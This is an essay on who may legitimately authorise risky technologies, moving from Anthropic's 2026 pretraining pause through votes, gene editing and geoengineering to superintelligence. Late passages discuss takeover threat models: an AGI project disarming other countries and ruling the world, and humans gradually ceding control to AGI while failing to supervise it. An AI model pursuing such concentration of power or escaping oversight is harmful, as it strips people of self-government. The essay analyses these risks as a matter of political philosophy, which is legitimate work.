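On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

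Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its model estimates a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continued the rest of its research, including much of the work that leads to more capable systems.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a version of the model Lifland used and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei would like the law to require a 60-day wait. Even that would have a limited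 effect, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These are estimates from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed. If they are roughly right, a short pause by one company barely delays either dangerous AI or the benefits of AI. Suppose the pause put off every benefit by three days, and that superintelligence would have ended all death the moment it arrived. About 510,000 people would die who could have lived, or 1 in 16,000 of the world's population. Even on that extreme assumption, the pause would save lives on balance if better security and alignment reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. The forecast of two to three days doesn't show whether they would, because it estimates only when dangerous systems will arrive, not how safe they will be.

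We also can't tell from the estimates whether it would have been permissible for Anthropic to train the model in November. If a hundred factories are poisoning a river, one factory would hardly change the water by stopping, but that doesn't give it a right to continue. Likewise, Anthropic would have no right to break into rival laboratories and wipe their computers, even though doing so might delay dangerous AI by much more than three days.

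The estimates are most useful to people deciding what kind of restraint to ask for. In September, after some temporary slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and that companies should use the extra time to put serious controls in place. A company can adopt such controls by itself, but making its competitors wait takes a law or an agreement, which would restrict builders who disagree with it and might delay treatment for patients who would rather take the risk.

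## Deciding together whether to go ahead

Whether a government permits or forbids a project that affects everyone, some people will have to live with a decision they opposed. Since getting everyone's consent is impossible, permission could come only from a decision that also binds people who object. Governments regularly make such decisions about roads and taxes, but it is much less clear who could make one for the whole world.

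### How a vote can bind people who lose it

Suppose a town votes 60% to 40% to add fluoride to its water. The 40% have not consented and can't easily avoid the fluoride, yet most people would say the town may go ahead. A person's consent can waive only their own rights, but collective authorisation works through a procedure that gives everybody a say and produces a single decision, which also binds the people who voted against it.

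*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, accepts that nobody could ask each person for consent and suggests that public deliberation might secure "community consent". The phrase is slightly misleading because someone whose community outvotes them has not consented. There must be some other reason why they should accept the result.

The town can give outvoted residents several reasons to accept the result. They had the same vote as everyone else, the town has only one water supply, and they can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election. The last reason doesn't apply if the project can't be reversed. Majority rule is also difficult to rely on because, as Goodin (2011) points out in *Democratically Binding*, somebody has to settle who may vote, and on what agenda, before anyone counts the votes.

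### Everyone affected, or everyone governed

In *Risky Science and Public Consent* (2024), an Undark podcast, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk says that decisions about risky research should include everyone affected, meaning "you and me and everyone else", and should not be left to scientists' good sense. She thinks several democratic methods could work, though she doesn't much like ballot measures.

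Pamuk appeals to the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it might give people outside a country a say in its decisions. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

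Goodin considers who should vote if everyone affected by a decision is entitled to a vote. Suppose a country votes on whether to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If it votes no, nothing changes for people abroad, so it seems that only its own citizens needed a vote. If it votes yes, everyone in the world is affected and should have had one. We would therefore have to know the result before we could say who was entitled to vote. Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which is nearly everybody. He adds that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference. He concludes that, ideally, everyone in the world would have a vote on everything.

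Random votes can sometimes do harm. Suppose 500 villagers vote 300 to 200 for a new bridge, and a million outsiders vote by tossing coins. The margin among the outsiders will typically be about 1,000 votes, far more than the villagers' majority of 100, so the villagers would get their bridge only about 54% of the time. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin 2024) describes a more practical arrangement, in which local voters decide local matters and a higher tier with limited powers deals with effects that cross borders. A project that affects everyone would belong to the higher tier, and no outsiders would be voting on it.

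Nozick objected to the principle that people should have a say in whatever affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will deeply affect all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Goodin can accept this, because he holds that the principle tells us who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, and that some matters are private. A builder could say that the project is private too, but the suitors are free to marry someone else, whereas nobody could avoid the project.

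The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to a government's authority. Its supporters reason from the fact that governments command people and punish disobedience. The principle fits ordinary practice better, since Americans don't vote in Canadian elections even though Canadian policy affects them. Goodin replies that states also claim authority over foreigners abroad. Many will prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency or plans a terrorist attack on them, so this principle too would give some foreigners a vote. But it would not give a say to a farmer in Kenya who objects when the United States licenses a geoengineering project, because the licence doesn't order him to do anything.

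The all-subjected principle explains well why a country's residents should control its ordinary laws. It is less convincing about projects that affect everyone, because a person who can't escape a project may have as much at stake as one who can't escape a law. Fung and Gray note that people can have a say without having a vote. The farmer might instead have a representative in treaty negotiations, or a right to make the American regulator consider the project's effect on his rainfall.

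Without something of this kind, one country would be deciding for everyone. Fung and Gray discuss Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the sky from an enormous gun. They ask whether the American public's support would be enough. If every American voted, including children, and 51% approved, about 2% of the world's people would have approved.

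International law already limits what a state can permit. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, required Canada to pay for damage that fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had done to farms in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may allow people to use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes to another state. A government's permission can therefore protect a builder from prosecution at home, but the builder's country still has obligations to people downwind in other states.

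### What a majority cannot authorise

Even a worldwide majority could not authorise everything. Goodin argues that the reasons for counting everyone's vote are also reasons for refusing to count votes for genocide or torture, and he sees such limits as part of democracy itself. He also denies that today's voters may bind later ones, who have an equal claim to make their own laws. He compares this to Mill's view that nobody may sell themselves into slavery, because the reasons for respecting people's choices don't support letting them give up their freedom to choose.

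These limits still allow governments to authorise some deadly risks, as they do whenever they build a road. The limits also can't rule out every irreversible act, since a dam may permanently flood a valley and still leave later voters able to govern themselves. But a vote to hand government to a machine that nobody could ever remove would, however large the majority, take from later voters the power that gave the majority its own authority. A serious risk of extinction raises the same problem, because there might be no later voters.

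Future generations would be entitled to vote under the all-affected principle, but they don't exist yet. Parents can speak for young children, whom they know and love, but Goodin shows why people can't speak for distant descendants in the same way. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, each with 1,023 other ancestors equally close to them. (Goodin gives a lower figure, but ten doublings make 1,024.) Nobody can be expected to take a personal interest in so many strangers.

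Goodin would protect these people through law instead, perhaps with a commissioner who could challenge policies on their behalf. He admits that a majority could ignore the commissioner or abolish the post. Israel's parliament created such a post in 2001 and let it lapse when the first commissioner's term ended.

Another safeguard is to require more than a bare majority, as many countries do for changes to their constitutions. If an irreversible project needed two-thirds of the vote, 35% of voters could block it. Blocking it would be hard on patients hoping for a cure, but its supporters could try again, whereas opponents would have no second chance once the project went ahead.

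### Lay citizens in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. It would have had P3 containment, the second strictest of four levels. Some Harvard biologists thought it unsafe, and after a local newspaper reported the story, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by a left-wing group of scientists critical of the research. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

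The council also asked for a review board. In a letter kept with the records of the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explains why he filled it with local residents. He thought that supporters and opponents would have competed to win over the neutral members. He also decided against experts, because the scientists were the ones arguing and most had already made up their minds. The residents he chose included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board and a businessman who had once been mayor.

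The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council voted 9–0 on 7 February to make most of the board's recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous experiments, set up a city committee to oversee the rest, and let officials fine violators $200 a day or close their laboratories.

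Sullivan had picked the board's members, and their advice was not binding. The authority came from the elected council, which could have rejected the recommendations and could later change the law. Residents who still opposed the laboratory had therefore lost in much the same way as the opponents of fluoride.

The process also suited builders better than many of them expected. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the ordinance forbade experiments that federal rules allowed. But when the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge partly because the city had already been through this dispute, while nearby towns might still ban the work.

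But Cambridge could authorise risks only to its own residents. Scheffler quotes the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee, who asked why anyone would talk just about Cambridge, since "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". Michael (1977), in *Who Decides Who Decides?*, reasoned that the whole world and future generations should therefore decide, but he settled for national decisions because no institution could bring them all together. He also warned that if citizens near a university could stop research, others would use the precedent against any work they found threatening, and the damage to science might be as bad as the feared accidents.

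In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), Science for the People said that every citizen should have a vote. There was no way to include the public, so the group argued that the research should wait until somebody created one. It also dismissed the expected benefits and suggested that diabetics could get enough insulin if slaughterhouses collected more pig pancreases. By 1982, American regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The group was wrong about the benefits, and waiting for a new political institution would have delayed them. Its error does not refute its claim about who should decide, but it shows that voters can be badly advised.

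### Consensus on editing embryos

Baltimore later chaired a committee that asked for far broader public approval than Cambridge had. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. Editing an embryo changes the germline, so descendants inherit the change. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's twelve organisers, most of them biologists or doctors, concluded that using germline editing to make babies would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

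The organisers had good reason to look beyond national borders, since edited genes could spread to any country. But they also said that each nation had final authority over what happened on its territory. They did not explain how broad a consensus had to be or who would decide whether one existed.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos that became twin girls. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned this as irresponsible, but also said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. Its criteria for acceptable use included a compelling medical need, strict oversight and "attention to societal effects". They no longer included consensus. The statement gave no reason for the change and said only that public acceptability would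 probably vary between places.

The demand for broad societal consensus faded gradually. In 2019 four of the 2015 organisers joined other scientists and ethicists in proposing a moratorium on heritable editing in the journal *Nature*. Under their proposal, once the moratorium ended, a country could allow a particular use only if there was broad societal consensus in that country, so even defenders of consensus had stopped asking for worldwide agreement. A third summit, held in London in 2023, called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being and encouraged further public debate.

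The research has continued. In June, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. In September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of its technique outweigh the risks. Success would go a long way towards meeting the first condition from 2015, but no laboratory result could meet the second.

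There is a case for dropping the second condition, which required consensus. Many people opposed in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s, and a similar requirement might have prevented millions of births. A few edited babies would also have little effect on the shared gene pool, so early trials may be mostly a matter for the families and their own legislature. Those would be good reasons to give the decision to legislatures openly. Instead, an unelected committee announced the condition on the public's behalf, and three years later a similar committee left it out.

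*Malleable Morality* quotes the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme, who thinks expert committees can coordinate temporary restraint but that only inclusive deliberation can make decisions about humanity's future legitimate. The paper also describes a citizens' jury on genome editing in Australia and a proposal for a global citizens' assembly. Such an assembly could represent the world's people much better than twelve organisers did, but it would still only advise governments unless they agreed to follow its decisions.

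### A balloon test in northern Sweden

Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to study one of the methods in Stephenson's novel on a tiny scale. Its researchers hoped to fly a balloon in June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The first flight would have tested only the equipment. Later flights might have released up to about two kilograms of a substance such as chalk dust, so that instruments could measure how the particles behaved and reflected sunlight.

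In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Sámi people in four countries, joined three Swedish environmental groups in a letter asking for the flight to be cancelled. They argued that using the technology could have catastrophic effects and might weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also complained that the project's advisory committee was almost entirely American and included nobody from Sweden. At the end of March the committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people there, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew from the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

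The balloon endangered hardly anyone. The letter was mostly about the possibility that somebody would later use the technology on the whole planet, and on that question the Saami Council had the same standing as any other affected group. A farmer in Bangladesh might want the research to continue, because a cooler planet could spare her crops. The council had the right to speak for its members and to point out who was missing from the discussion, but neither it nor Harvard's committee could decide for the farmer whether to go ahead.

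The Swedish decision did not stop anyone elsewhere, either. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which then said it would ban such experiments. The researchers who had set up an advisory committee, by contrast, ended up stopping. If only cautious people have to answer objections, consultation will tend to stop them while reckless people carry on, unless the law applies to both.

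### Whether democracies should allow AGI

Companies developing AI have faced no equivalent of the Cambridge hearings, but the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal think they should. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive task at least as well as the median person. They complain that public debate has focused on guardrails and skipped the question of whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to go ahead on their own, and cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline a technology.

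"Self-evidently" is too strong. Nobody voted on whether to invent the smartphone, and a democracy that required a vote on every influential product would not be very free. A defender of the companies could add that legislatures have known about their plans for years and could have stopped them. But if a legislature has never voted on whether companies may build AGI, its silence is not consent and just leaves the usual presumption of liberty in place. The board members in Simmons's example consented by staying silent only because their chairman had asked them a question.

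Lazar and Pascal's more original argument is that AGI could end democracy even if it did exactly what people asked. If it governed better than officials, people would be tempted to let it run agencies, and then to let it set the agencies' priorities. They would hand over control gradually, through many small decisions that each seemed sensible. Being able to switch the system off would not help much, because research on automation suggests that people who supervise a reliable machine often fail to step in when they should.

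If this argument is right, voters could lose their power without ever deciding to give it up. A good way to prevent this would be to vote on each major transfer of power separately and to keep human institutions able to take the power back. AGI could still be built under these rules, so the argument supports strict limits on its use in government more directly than a ban on developing it. It would support a ban if nobody could expect those limits to hold.

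### Public buy-in for superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in" for development itself. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from both ends of American politics.

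Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that such statements are too vague to turn into policy. This is a fair criticism of "strong public buy-in", which could mean a poll or a referendum, held in America or worldwide. Supporters can answer that a short statement should set a goal and leave the details to lawmakers. But the organisers of the gene-editing summit also left the details to others, and their condition was gone within three years.

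Critics can also ask why the statement requires strong support to lift a prohibition but doesn't specify how much is needed to impose one. The difference makes sense if the ban comes from legislatures, because they could repeal it, while a launch might be irreversible. It would be much harder to defend if the ban needed an authority that nobody could remove.

A third worry is that scientists may not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it, in which case the two conditions would amount to a permanent ban. That objection applies to the scientific condition, not to public buy-in.

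### Polls, promises and panels

Opinion polls give a rough idea of how far the public is from buying in. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

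The wording matters in both cases. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would never accept it, and someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting anyone to stop. Americans are also unusually wary. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. However, the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole.

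Even if 80% of people everywhere told pollsters that they wanted superintelligence, nobody would have authorised it. Survey respondents give an opinion on a question somebody else wrote, often without having thought about it before, and those in the minority have had no chance to persuade them. They are not deciding anything, just as voters who say they want lower taxes are not passing a budget. Polls can still show that a claim to speak for the public is false, and these polls are strong evidence against any American company's claim that people have already agreed.

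Company promises have a different weakness. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These measures may well make AI safer, but they leave open whether the companies should build superintelligence at all, and a company can usually withdraw from a voluntary commitment. An elected president's involvement gives the accord some public standing in the United States, but people in other countries have no say in it.

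Advisory panels can be much more thoughtful than polls, but the people who set them up choose the question and can ignore the answer. Lazar and Pascal make this point by distinguishing democratic inputs from democratic control. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) borrow Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation in urban planning, which ranks consultation well below real power. They put companies that collect users' views but keep control of their systems on the second-lowest of four tiers.

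AI might let far more people take part in such panels. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people help divide a budget between AI safety priorities by three methods. Participants joined a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Most preferred taking part themselves, but sending an agent made up 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the difference in perceived fairness.

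In a separate experiment with simulated people, agents instructed to write at length or to be less cooperative had more influence. The choice of AI model also affected the result, so a person could lose influence by having the wrong agent. Better technology may fix some of this, but the participants' decision would still be advice rather than authorisation, because someone else had defined the budget they were dividing and no government or company had promised to follow the decision.

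### A body with authority over everyone

A worldwide decision about superintelligence would need an institution that could make and enforce it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could itself become a world government. If its developers could make the system obey them, and the system then improved AI so quickly that theirs soon far surpassed everyone else's, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. Whoever controlled the project would then decide what happened to the rest of the world.

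Forethought does not predict that a project will gain power over people in every country, but treats it as a serious possibility. It notes that a private company's own government would probably step in first. If a project did gain such power, people in every country should have a say under both the all-affected and all-subjected principles. Even someone who thinks that only the governed need a say would have to include them, because they would all be subject to the project's power.

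The note argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the first AGI project. A company is designed to make money, and its chief executive could become a dictator. A single government could turn authoritarian, whereas members of a coalition could oppose one another. The coalition would govern under interim rules that expire after a fixed period, and each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Forethought rejects giving each person one vote because a country might use AGI to multiply its population and take over. It also rejects giving each country one vote because a citizen of a small state would then have over a hundred times the power of an American.

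These proposals would make a dictatorship less likely, but they would leave most of humanity without a vote. One of Forethought's two main defences is that the United States would probably refuse to join a global democracy, so insisting on one might lead it to build AGI alone. That is a good practical reason to prefer a coalition to the likely alternative. But it does not give the coalition authority over everyone else, because a country can't gain the right to rule others by refusing to share power with them.

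The other defence is about moral diversity. Going from one dictator to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80. But an excluded Nigerian has no more say under the coalition than under the dictator, even if the coalition is likely to treat her better. Forethought also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. This is a reason to protect a world body against authoritarian takeovers, but it hardly justifies excluding whole populations, including the many people in them who want democracy.

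Forethought proposes giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. The assurances would be hard to make credible. If the coalition could disarm every other country, outsiders would depend on its goodwill, and on Pettit's theory it would dominate them even if it always kept its word.

The interim rules face a similar problem. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite consortium whose members adopted temporary arrangements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. The United States controlled most of the votes at first and ended up with a smaller share. But it was giving up control of a telephone network, and its partners could have built their own satellites. A coalition with an overwhelming advantage in AI would have far more to lose by stepping down, and nobody outside it could force it to.

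Kant warned in 1795 that a single state ruling the whole world would become a "soulless despotism". He preferred a federation of free states, and a body that authorised superintelligence could follow the same principle. Goodin's higher tier would have only limited powers. It might be able to approve or refuse a few kinds of dangerous project, with no authority to build one itself and no army. Member states would enforce its decisions through their own courts and police, and they could amend its powers by treaty. Such a body would be much less able to dominate anyone than Forethought's coalition would be, but also less able to stop a powerful member that had decided to build superintelligence anyway.
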